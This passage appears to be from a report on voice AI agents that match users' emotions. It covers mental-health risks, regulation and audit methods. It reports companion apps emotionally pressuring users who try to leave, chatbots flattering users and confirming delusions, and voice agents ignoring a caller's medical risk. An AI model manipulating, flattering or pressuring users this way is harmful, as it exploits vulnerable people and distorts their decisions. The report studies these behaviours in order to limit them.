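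These values are invented because nobody seems to have measured *c* for voice agents. *c* may also differ between people, and a furious caller who finds a calm voice patronising could get angrier. Current agents mostly match arousal weakly, so they are more likely to escalate a conversation through their words than their tone.

Matching elation may be riskier than matching anger, because designers are less likely to guard against it. Sympatheia was trained to reply calmly to angry and anxious users but in a lively way to excited ones. A person entering a manic episode can sound like someone with good news. A friend would eventually get tired or worried, but an agent could keep matching the person's enthusiasm all night.

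Evidence that chatbots worsen mental illness is growing, but it isn't about voice. Researchers in Denmark screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found several cases of apparent harm, mainly worsened delusions but also possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Futurism reports that 181 patient notes mentioned chatbots and that symptoms appeared to worsen in dozens of patients.

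Records like these can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because doctors may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. They also make it hard to separate the effect of a chatbot from that of an illness that was already getting worse, and people may use chatbots more as they become ill. According to the university, chatbots confirm the delusions. That is closer to flattery than to affective mirroring, since a chatbot could do it without matching the user's emotion.

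Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, nevertheless thinks the evidence justifies a warning. He told Fortune (2026) that using chatbots is risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A San Francisco lawsuit, summarised in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, alleges that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The alleged harm came from what the chatbot told him rather than how it sounded.

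No documented case or experiment appears to show a voice agent worsening panic, rage or mania by matching the user's tone. But the mechanism is plausible enough that designers shouldn't wait for such evidence before guarding against it, particularly since an agent loses little by keeping a calm tone with someone who is very agitated.

### What separates the cases

Changing one detail at a time shows which features matter. Suppose the insurer's agent uses the same soft voice to get the widower to accept a low settlement. Only the purpose has changed, but the case is now as bad as that of the companion app. Purpose is also the hardest feature to see from outside, because a voice used to comfort someone can sound identical to one used to lower their resistance.

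The companion app's emotion-matching isn't necessarily manipulative if it serves the *user's interest*. If the agent asks the lonely man for his sister's number so that it can remind him to call her on Sundays, his loneliness is a reason to share the number. On Noggle's account, the emotion then draws his attention to something relevant. The agent still shouldn't claim to know how loneliness feels.

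*Visibility* is only a partial safeguard. If the companion app announced that its voice is synthetic and adapts to the user's mood, the man would be less likely to believe that someone shares his loneliness. But he might still respond to the voice, just as the marketing expert responded to advertisements she saw through. Companies should tell users about mirroring, but disclosure doesn't make every use of it acceptable.

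The *moment* matters because an emotion can distort only a decision that is still open. The holiday agent may affect the purchase if it celebrates while the buyer is reading the cancellation terms, but not if it celebrates after she has paid and can no longer cancel.

Companion apps already seem to make emotional appeals when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six apps replied when users said goodbye. In five of them, between 13.5% and 59% of replies were emotionally manipulative, averaging 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, produced none, which shows that an app can let people leave without pressuring them. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. Raters judged messages rather than voices, so the result isn't evidence about tone.

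Emotion-matching is hardest to defend just before a request that benefits the company and that the user would probably refuse when calmer. The companion app's matching before it asks for contacts is a clear example. The holiday agent's excitement is another if the buyer is about to pay for something she had already decided she didn't want.

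## What limits apply to emotion-matching, and what limits are proposed?

The main AI laws in the European Union, China, California and New York don't ban emotion-matching in itself. They regulate things close to it, such as reading emotions from voices, manipulating people and offering AI companions. A bank's agent and a companion app can therefore use exactly the same voice under quite different rules:

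| Rule | Bank's service agent | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Applies only if significant harm is likely | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| EU duty to give notice of emotion recognition | Applies if the agent infers emotion from the voice | Applies if the app infers emotion from the voice |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Probably apply if the agent infers emotion from the voice | May apply if the app infers emotion from the voice |
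| China's rules on human-like AI | Normally don't apply | Apply |
| California and New York companion laws | Don't apply to pure customer service | Apply |

### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, could cover mirroring that callers don't notice. But according to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a banned system must also distort people's behaviour or aim to, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

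The harm condition excludes most everyday cases. If the holiday agent's excitement sells a buyer a room upgrade she didn't want, she has lost some money but probably hasn't suffered significant harm. An insurer that used a soft voice to talk a widower out of most of a life-insurance payment would be much closer to breaking the law. The law covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's decision. It could still argue that a model that learned to mirror by itself isn't using a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

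A separate ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness and grief aren't on that list. The ban would cover a companion app that exploits a user's isolation only if a court treated that isolation as a social situation.

The Act also bans inferring emotions from people's voices, faces or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. As the Commission interprets this, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A voice agent that interviews job applicants may not infer their emotions, and neither may a language tutor that a school requires its pupils to use. Someone learning independently at home may use the same tutor.

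The Act also imposes duties on *emotion recognition systems*, whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call-centre system that uses tone, pitch and volume to work out whether customers are happy or angry. Voice companions may qualify too. Software that detects a raised voice or a whisper qualifies only if it uses that to infer an emotion.

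The definition depends on detecting emotion rather than matching it, so it covers an agent that infers that a caller is angry and then calms her down. It arguably doesn't cover one that simply gets louder when she does, like the style-matching agent of Hoegen and colleagues, even though that agent is more likely to make her angrier. A pipeline that infers her mood only from a transcript is probably exempt too, because the Commission doesn't treat written text as biometric data. Speech-to-speech models are harder to classify because they can respond to tone without producing a label such as "angry".

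Since 2 August 2026, companies using emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it by the start of the interaction. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they can do this orally, and the AI Act doesn't require them to give reasons, although data protection law may. A bank could therefore comply by opening each call with "This system detects emotions in your voice," without mentioning that the agent also adjusts its own voice.

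The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it doesn't ban it. Companies were supposed to meet the stricter requirements for these systems from August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to finish its guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of 2026. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the courts may read the Act differently.

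### China

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft might cover either only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version exempts customer service that doesn't involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

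A bank's agent that matches a caller's tone for five minutes is therefore probably exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if the agent remembers her and asks about her sick mother every time she calls. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Measures' imprecise definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*.

For companion apps, the Measures are much more specific about emotion than the AI Act is. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, includes these provisions:

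- Article 8 bans content that draws private information out of users. It also bans pandering that makes users emotionally dependent and harms their real relationships, and psychological manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
- Article 10 forbids companies to make psychological control or dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 13 requires a service that detects extreme mood swings to respond promptly with calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
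- Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and not to keep the user there by continuing the conversation.

A companion app that uses a sad voice to get a lonely man's contacts could break the rules on both private information and manipulation. Article 13 comes close to requiring a complementary response, but it covers only the content of the reply, so an app might comply by saying calming words in an agitated voice.

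China's fines are small compared with the EU's. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

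### California and New York

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's law covers AI systems that simulate a continuing relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. California's law covers systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. Both exempt agents that only do customer service, so neither applies to the bank's agent.

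California also exempts stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that started matching its owner's moods could arguably lose that exemption, which is the closest either law comes to regulating tone of voice.

Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a person. California requires operators to disclose this when a reasonable person might be misled, and to repeat the reminder every three hours for users they know are minors. An app could meet all these requirements and still match a lonely man's sad tone while asking for his contacts.

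In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares these laws with China's draft and argues that the American approach lets users decide what kind of artificial intimacy they want and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. The difference matters for emotion-matching because its most likely harms, such as an unwise purchase or a regretted disclosure, are far from extreme.

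### Voluntary rules

The engineering association IEEE published a standard on emulated empathy, IEEE 7014-2024. It covers ethical practice in designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, so it applies to matching as well as detection. It doesn't specify how closely an agent may match a caller's emotions.

The Hume Initiative, a non-profit linked to Hume AI, the company whose voice interface the banking experiment used, has a stricter principle. Its guidelines say that AI with access to emotional cues shouldn't treat human emotion as a means to an end. Taken literally, this would rule out matching a buyer's excitement just to sell her an upgrade. Hume AI requires its customers to follow the guidelines, but that leaves enforcement to a company that earns money from them.

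The large AI companies have mostly written about reliance and flattery rather than tone of voice. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to discourage them from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, they should not foster reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection, and should appeal to emotions only when this is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's test for manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but the addition covers models that could change beliefs and behaviour at a severe scale, not minor influence such as a slightly too cheerful tone on a sales call.

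None of these documents appears to limit how far an agent's voice may follow a user's. Each company can also rewrite its policy at any time.

### Notice and an off switch

The notice required by EU law would be more useful if it also told users about the matching and how to turn it off: "I adjust my voice to how you sound. Say 'plain voice' if you'd rather I didn't." This would address hidden influence, since people rarely notice mimicry on their own.

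Nobody seems to have tested whether such a notice changes how people respond to matching. Listeners in Fan and Liu's study trusted a speaker less when they believed it was an AI, so labels can matter, but that label wasn't about matching. People can also give in to pressure they fully understand, as the daughter who cancelled her trip to New York did. An off switch is therefore more valuable than a notice, because it changes what the agent does.

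Switching off emotion-matching may make customers less satisfied. In the banking experiment, customers were much more satisfied with the empathic assistant when things went wrong. Its kind words may explain that, though, and a switch that affected only the voice would not change the words. A bigger problem is that many people never change default settings. A woman whose rent has gone missing is unlikely to begin the call by choosing a voice, so the default will matter more than the option to change it.

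### No matching during sales, consent or requests for private data

This limit applies while emotion can still distort a decision. It is intuitively appealing, but there is little direct evidence that emotion-matching makes people buy or disclose more.

The shopping experiment suggests that a ban on matching alone would be too narrow. Its authoritative voice steered people towards the promoted product without matching anyone's mood. A company barred from matching could use one persuasive voice for everyone. A better rule would require the agent to use the same even voice for the company's offer and for the alternatives, including declining the offer.

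In van Baaren's experiment with the dropped pens, the experimenter copied people before needing their help. If the effect is real, an agent could match a caller for ten minutes, switch to a neutral voice for the request and still benefit from the earlier matching. The limit would therefore have to cover the conversation leading up to the request as well.

On a sales line, that could mean the whole call. A salesperson might reasonably object that this bans a normal part of friendly conversation without evidence of harm. But if matching doesn't increase sales, the company loses little by giving it up, and if it does, the limit is more justified.

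The main drawback for users is awkwardness. An insurer's voice agent may have to ask a widower to release his wife's medical records, and it would be unkind for the agent to turn brisk when it asks. A fixed, gentle voice would avoid this, provided the insurer used it whether or not he agreed.

### Calm replies to anger and panic

An agent that mirrors a caller's agitation can escalate it. One guide to a better default is how people respond when they play the agent. In *Neutral by Default*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 50 people listen to three recordings: an angry voice describing a betrayal by a friend or relative, a sad one describing children suffering, and a frightened one describing a dead body in the woods. After each recording, participants had up to 20 seconds to reply aloud as if they were the agent.

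Software classified the emotion in the 150 replies. Neutral replies were the most common overall, and people rarely answered anger with anger. They matched sadness more often, especially the women, many of whom answered the sad recording in a sad voice. Women's replies to anger varied more than men's, which were mostly neutral.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a neutral first reply is a safe default. Their study shows how people chose to reply, but not whether the replies worked, because no recipients rated them. Participants were also told to comfort or calm the speaker, which largely ruled out shouting back. The software may also have labelled some gentle, sympathetic voices as neutral.

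*Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reports the same tendency in 242 recordings from 60 people. It may not be independent evidence, because the 2026 study also started with 60 recruits, before dropping ten with unusable audio, and used the same three negative scenarios. The earlier paper also reports that people answered a happy recording mostly in neutral or happy voices.

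These results suggest that a sensible starting point is to avoid matching anger, match sadness only gently, and match cheerfulness in moderation. Dindar and colleagues chose a similar approach for Sympatheia, and China's rule on extreme moods is consistent with it.

A calm voice can also be the wrong response. A caller with a serious complaint may feel dismissed by a soothing voice, which could make her angrier, and no experiment has ruled this out. Someone in danger may need an agent that sounds urgent. In the role-swapping study, women spoke faster to the frightened voice than to the sad one (p = .04), but Ma and colleagues compared several features and groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

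Emotion detection is also unreliable: the recogniser in the virtual-reality agent missed four in five angry utterances. A cap on the agent's own loudness and speed would work without detection. It would also limit how loudly and quickly the agent spoke to someone in a manic episode. The cap would need an exception for emergencies, and the agent could still acknowledge in words that the caller has every reason to be upset.

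### No training on engagement

If a company rewards a model for keeping people talking, the model may learn to mirror, flatter or plead, even if nobody intended it to. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those ratings measure approval rather than time spent, and the flattery was in text, but the case shows that rewarding a model for pleasing users can change its manner in ways its developer didn't want.

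The evidence that engagement itself does harm is weaker, since the four-week trial found only a correlation between heavy use and worse outcomes.

China forbids companion services from making dependence a goal, and Article 16 of its Measures restricts training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

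A complete ban on using engagement data would discard useful information. If callers keep hanging up on a bank's agent, the bank should know and fix the problem. A narrower rule could let companies use the data to find faults but not as a reward in training. For customer service, they could reward solving the caller's problem instead, although that is harder to measure. Success is even harder to measure for a companion app, whose users may just want to chat.

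Companies could also get around a ban that covered only training. An engineer could try four voices on random users and keep the one they talk to longest, which selects for the same thing without training the model. The limit should therefore also apply to choosing between versions.

### Stricter defaults for minors

Children may be more likely than adults to believe that a voice agent really is sad when it sounds sad with them. A cautious default for minors' companion apps would turn off matching, forbid the agent to claim feelings and make it easy to leave. China goes further, banning virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18 and requiring parental consent before children under 14 use other human-like services.

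The experiments described so far tested students and other adults, so they offer almost no guidance about children. The case for this limit is that caution is warranted and that a child can't be expected to judge why a company made its app sound a certain way.

To apply different defaults to children, a company has to know which users are children. It could ask for identity documents or estimate age from the voice, but both mean collecting more personal data from everyone. In the EU, a company that estimates age from biometric data must tell people so, according to the European Commission. Teenagers might also lose something they value, particularly those with nobody else to talk to. Turning off the matching but keeping the sympathetic words would reduce that loss.

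Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. 董 and 汪 criticise the Chinese Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and propose considering mental condition. An adult at the start of a manic episode may need more protection from an enthusiastic agent than a healthy 17-year-old. But trying to diagnose users would raise much worse privacy problems than checking their age, so safe defaults for everyone are probably a better solution.

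### The same advice whatever the user's mood

This limit would stop an agent from changing its facts, prices or recommendations to suit a caller's mood. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warm models tended to make this kind of change when sad users were mistaken. If the woman with the missing rent typed the wrong account number, the agent should tell her so whether she is crying or shouting.

The evidence for this limit is better than for most of the others, although it comes from text. The case for it also doesn't depend on the unproven claim that matching makes people comply, because wrong advice can hurt a caller even if she doesn't like the agent. OpenAI's Model Spec already has a similar rule for text, which is that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

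Applying the rule too literally, though, would make agents worse, because emotion is sometimes evidence about what a person needs. The live voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested hung up on a crying caller just as they did on a calm one, which was the wrong response.

The limit should therefore stop a caller's emotion from changing what the agent presents as true or what it charges, but let it change the order, length and urgency of the reply and prompt offers of extra help. A panicking caller might hear "Your money is safe" first, if that is true, while a calm caller hears the transaction details first. Recommendations are harder to limit this way, because an agent might rightly advise a distraught widower to wait a week before choosing an investment but let a calm customer choose today. A workable rule is that a caller's distress can justify more caution or more help, but never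 a worse offer or a more expensive product.

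## How could an outsider test whether an agent keeps to the limits?

With a phone line and a set of recordings, an outsider could check several of these limits without the company's help. A full audit would test whether the agent's voice follows the user's (behaviour), whether the user's tone changes what the agent offers or asks for (substance), and whether matching changes what users do (outcome). Nobody appears to have run all three tests on one agent, but most of the methods exist:

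| Layer | Existing methods | What an auditor would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Emotion scoring, regression, entrainment measures | A matching slope for each emotion, and a pass mark |
| Substance | Tests that fix the words and change the voice | Cases in which prices, facts and data requests must stay the same |
| Outcome | Randomised trials of product features | A switch that turns off vocal matching and nothing else |

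### Measuring the matching slope

The auditor first writes sentences whose words don't reveal a mood, such as "The payment left my account on Monday." Actors record each one neutrally and then in several emotions at different strengths. The auditor plays every recording to the agent in a fresh call, scores the arousal of the spoken reply, and fits a line:

$$\text{agent's arousal} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{user's arousal} + \text{error}$$

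Here $\beta$ is the matching slope and $\alpha$ is how aroused the agent sounds when the user's arousal is zero. With invented average scores on a scale from −1 to 1, the results might look like this:

| User's arousal | Reply to a happy voice | Reply to an angry voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (neutral recording) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The slope is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the user's squared deviations. The user's average is 0.4 in both columns, so

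$$\beta_{\text{happy}} = \frac{(-0.4)(-0.2) + 0 + (0.4)(0.2)}{0.16 + 0 + 0.16} = 0.5$$

$$\beta_{\text{angry}} = \frac{(-0.4)(0.1) + 0 + (0.4)(-0.1)}{0.16 + 0 + 0.16} = -0.25$$

This agent's arousal rises half as much as a happy caller's, but the agent gets calmer as an angry caller gets angrier. If the auditor pooled the data for the two emotions, the slope would be 0.125, and the agent would seem to barely react to anyone. The same calculation with valence scores would show how much the agent's pleasantness follows the caller's.

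The auditor should also report how aroused the agent sounds on average. An agent that sounds equally thrilled with every caller has a slope of 0 but could still break a cap on loudness or speed. Someone should rate a transcript of the replies separately, because an agent can endorse a caller's outrage in a calm voice.

A limit such as "don't match anger" also needs a numerical pass mark, which existing rules don't seem to provide. Suppose the auditor allows a slope of up to 0.1 and measures 0.02. If replies typically scatter by 0.2 around the line, 100 independent replies give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.14. The agent doesn't pass, because the interval extends above 0.1. With 600 replies, the interval is about −0.03 to 0.07, and the agent passes. The auditor shouldn't pass an agent just because its slope isn't significantly different from zero, since a company could then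 pass by allowing only a few test calls.

Another advantage of recordings is that they can't react to the agent, so if its replies differ systematically between the calm and angry versions of a sentence, the agent must be responding to the voice. To catch matching that builds up slowly, the auditor could also play a series of recordings in which a caller gets angrier over five turns. The lines would have to make sense whatever the agent answered ("I still don't know where my money is"), so the call would be less natural than a real one.

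### Proximity, convergence and synchrony

An auditor who has only recordings of real calls can't control how users sound. The standard measures for such conversations come from Levitan and Hirschberg, in *Measuring acoustic-prosodic entrainment with respect to multiple levels and dimensions*, who analysed twelve conversations between people playing computer games together. They defined three kinds of entrainment:

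- *Proximity* means that two speakers sound similar in absolute terms. At the level of turns, Levitan and Hirschberg compared the end of one speaker's turn with the start of the partner's next turn. Proximity is present if that difference is smaller than the average difference from ten random stretches of the same partner's speech.
- *Convergence* means that the difference shrinks over time. They measured it by correlating the size of the difference with the time elapsed, so a negative correlation indicates convergence.
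- *Synchrony* means that the speakers' voices rise and fall together, however far apart they are. It is the correlation between the adjacent stretches of speech.

An agent that always speaks 10 decibels more quietly than its user shows perfect synchrony but no convergence. If the agent instead stays at 72 decibels while the user rises steadily from 60 to 72, the gap closes, which counts as convergence even though the agent hasn't changed its voice.

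In the game conversations, synchrony was strongest for loudness (a correlation of 0.47 for average loudness) and weaker for average pitch (0.28) and speaking rate (0.15). Convergence from turn to turn was tiny, with no correlation stronger than −0.06. Levitan and Hirschberg repeated each correlation on ten random shuffles of the data and accepted a result only if at least nine of them produced no significant correlation. The apparent convergence in loudness failed this check. An auditor with millions of calls would need the same precaution, because almost any correlation is statistically significant in a sample that large.

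UTDT's *Entrainment metrics*, a free software library, measures proximity, convergence and synchrony in pitch, loudness and speech rate. An auditor could apply the same formulas to arousal and valence scores. *Analysis and Utilization of Entrainment on Acoustic and Emotion Features* (2022), which did something similar with emotion features in dialogue, found strong evidence only for proximity. The correlations for convergence and synchrony were near zero.

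The choice of measure can decide the result. *Measuring Prosodic Entrainment in Conversation* (Kruyt, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) applied 12 methods to the same 20 conversations and got inconsistent answers. For typical pitch, five pairs matched each other from turn to turn on the proximity test. On the synchrony test, three pairs' pitch moved together and three pairs' pitch moved in opposite directions. In a regression across all the conversations, a speaker's pitch rose by 0.16 hertz for each extra hertz in the partner's previous utterance. A company and its critics could each find a method that supported them, so the auditor should choose one publicly before seeing the data.

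### Who is following whom?

Even a reliable correlation between their voices doesn't show that the agent is matching the user, because users also converge towards machines. In *Prosodic alignment toward emotionally expressive speech* (Cohn, Predeck and colleagues, 2021), 66 students repeated words such as "awesome" after hearing them from Amazon's Alexa and from a woman, each in a neutral and an expressive voice. After the expressive versions, the students' words became longer, and their pitch became higher and more varied.

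The coefficients that Cohn and colleagues report give a rough matching slope for the students. Alexa's expressive words were 224 milliseconds longer than its neutral ones, and the students lengthened theirs by about 69 milliseconds, a slope of 0.31. The woman's expressive words were 103 milliseconds longer, and the students lengthened theirs by about 33, a slope of 0.32. By this measure, they followed the machine about as closely as the person. Pitch is harder to compare because Alexa's average pitch hardly changed between the two versions. The students were also told to repeat words, which encourages imitation, so people may follow a voice agent less closely in conversation.

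Other results suggest that they do, or at least that they follow machines less than they follow people. In *Imitating Siri* (Cohn, Ferenc Segedin and Zellou), people imitated Siri's voices, but less than human ones. *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* found that adults in a group matched one another's arousal and valence within a turn, but neither adults nor families matched the agent, an animated alien. The alien asked all the questions, so people may have treated it as an interviewer rather than a member of the group.

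Text conversations show a different imbalance. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more often a reply contains a feature when the previous message contains it:

$$P(\text{feature in reply} \mid \text{feature in message}) - P(\text{feature in reply})$$

In English conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, the average score for function words such as pronouns and articles was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users. For common nouns, ChatGPT averaged 0.442 and its users 0.141. The noun scores partly reflect the topic, since an answer about a contract has to mention the contract, but topic explains less of the difference in function words. Because the measure is directional, an auditor could use it to check whether an agent's angry words follow the user's or the user's follow the agent's.

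For voices, the auditor can separate the two directions with a *lead-lag analysis*, which tests whose changes come first. It needs two regressions across the turns of a call:

$$\text{agent}_t = a_1 + m\,\text{user}_t + p\,\text{agent}_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{user}_{t+1} = a_2 + c\,\text{agent}_t + q\,\text{user}_t + \text{error}$$

Each user turn comes just before the agent turn with the same number. The first equation estimates *m*, how far the agent follows the user after allowing for how the agent already sounded. The second estimates *c*, how far the user then follows the agent. If *m* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.05, the agent follows the user much more than the user follows the agent. *m* and *c* also determine how much a caller's panic could escalate, so the same analysis could supply a first estimate of the missing *c*.

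The estimates can be wrong if something outside the two voices affects both. For example, a refused payment might upset the caller and also trigger an urgent warning from the agent. *Moving to Communicate, Moving to Interact* (2019), which used a related method to identify the leader in pairs of musicians, discarded any result showing influence in both directions because an outside cause often produces that pattern. This rule would be too strict for a voice agent because it would also discard cases where each voice makes the other more and more agitated, which are the most important for the audit to find.

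A better safeguard is to compare each real call with a sham one. Kruyt and colleagues paired a speaker with values from people who had never talked to that speaker, taken from the same stage of their conversations. An auditor could similarly pair a caller with the agent's replies to other callers who had also just had a payment refused. Any matching that remains in the sham calls comes from the situation rather than from the caller's voice. Where the auditor can make test calls, recordings are still better because they rule out the user following the agent.

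### Does the user's tone change the offer?

To test the substance layer, the auditor again plays identical words in different tones, but compares what the agent *does*. Test calls could include a report of a missing payment or a request for a price, a refund or loan advice. The auditor would also count the pieces of optional personal information the agent requests.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* has a good test to copy, VoxParity. It has 183 scenarios in which the words stay fixed but the sound of the call changes. VoxParity scores the agent's action, such as scheduling a disconnection, so no judge has to decide whether a reply seems appropriate.

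VoxParity also runs each system on a written transcript, if the system supports it, and runs a pipeline that makes its choices without access to the voice. A system passes if switching from transcript to audio improves its choices more than it improves the pipeline's. Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test passed.

VoxParity rewards agents for changing their actions when the caller's voice warrants it, whereas in most of the cases here the action should stay the same. An auditor needs both kinds of test, because an agent that ignores the caller's voice would pass every test of consistency. In one VoxParity scenario, treating the caller like everyone else is a serious failure, because a medical monitor beeps in the background while the caller agrees to have the electricity cut off. The four leading systems all recognised the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway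 and none applied the hold that the rules require.

The auditor also has to allow for chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. With only one call in each tone, a random difference could look like favouritism. Suppose an agent normally offers a fee waiver in 30% of calls, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 40% for angry callers. The auditor would need about 350 calls in each tone to have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

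A speaker's voice alone can change an agent's answers. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) found that a speaker's age, gender and accent consistently influenced decisions and recommendations. In one of the more biased cases in *VIBE* (2026), a model disproportionately suggested cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. The same actor should therefore record every tone of a sentence. If a woman recorded all the sad versions and a man all the angry ones, the auditor could mistake a gender bias for a response to emotion.

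Existing tests of manipulation in text could be adapted for voice. The study of companion apps that pressured users who said goodbye could be repeated with the same "I should go now" spoken cheerfully in one call and in a lonely voice in another. If the app pleads more often when the user sounds lonely, it is using the user's emotion to keep them there. The test that found warm models agreeing with sad users' mistakes could use spoken rather than written sadness.

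### Does matching change what users do?

Testing the outcome layer requires a randomised experiment on users. The company, or an auditor with its cooperation, would switch off vocal matching for a random group of users and compare their purchases, optional disclosures and session length with everyone else's. Each user should stay in one group, since someone who had a matching agent yesterday may still trust it today.

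When the matching is turned off, the agent should speak the same words in a fixed, gentle voice. Switching to a monotone would give the experiment the same flaw as those that compared a mimic with someone sitting rigidly. The auditor could add a third group whose agent follows the emotion of a different caller, like the control suggested earlier for the virtual-reality agent.

The closest precedent is a 2005 study by Nass and colleagues, which Cohn and colleagues describe. Drivers used a navigation system with a happy or a sad voice. When the voice matched their mood, they had fewer accidents, spoke more and were more satisfied with the system. The study tested matching more directly than most later work, but it had no neutral voice for comparison. Talking more to a car also differs from disclosing private information.

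The number of users needed depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison of two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| True effect (*d*) | Users per group |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 393 |
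| 0.15 | 698 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

In the earlier example, mirroring affected compliance only through liking, which gave a *d* of 0.15. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,400 people in total. Rare purchases require far more people, and an experiment would need about 58,000 callers per group to detect a rise in room upgrades from 10% to 10.5%. A company with 20 million calls a year gets enough callers for both groups in about two days, while a university might never recruit that many.

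If the experiment finds no difference, the auditor's conclusion depends partly on the number of users. With 1,570 users per group and an observed difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The auditor must also measure the matching slope in both groups, because switching off matching would change very little in an agent that hardly matched anyone. A null result from such an agent would provide no evidence about agents that match closely.

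Session length is also hard to interpret. A few people who talk for hours can dominate the average, and a longer service call may mean only that the agent was slow to solve the problem.

An outside researcher could run a smaller version without the company's cooperation by recruiting volunteers and routing their calls through real-time voice-altering software like the tools mentioned earlier. The software would flatten the rises and falls in the agent's voice for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. The other half's calls should pass through the same software with the flattening off, so that delays and distortion affect both groups. Nobody seems to have tried this with a commercial voice agent. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also spend and disclose less freely than real customers.

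### Errors in scoring emotion

Emotion-recognition software can make an agent seem to match the user less than it does. Random errors in the *user's* scores shrink the measured slope to the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in those scores that is real. If that share is 60%, a true slope of 0.5 will appear as 0.3, and an agent could pass because the software was inaccurate. The auditor can largely avoid this by having many people rate the test recordings beforehand and using their average ratings as the user's scores.

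Systematic errors in scoring the agent's *replies* can change the slope, while random errors only make it less precise. For example, software trained on people might underrate how excited a synthetic voice sounds. Two of the studies closest to this audit, Thebaud and colleagues' benchmark and the experiment with the alien, used emotion scores from the same family of software, so a flaw in that software could affect both.

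Differences in accent and culture also cause errors. The recogniser in the virtual-reality agent, for example, missed most of its Korean speakers' anger. If software scores every speaker with a certain accent as slightly too aroused, the average is wrong but the slope is unaffected. But if it can't tell anger from calm in that accent, its scores are useless for estimating the slope. The auditor should calculate slopes separately for different accents, and have listeners from each language community rate some of the recordings and replies.

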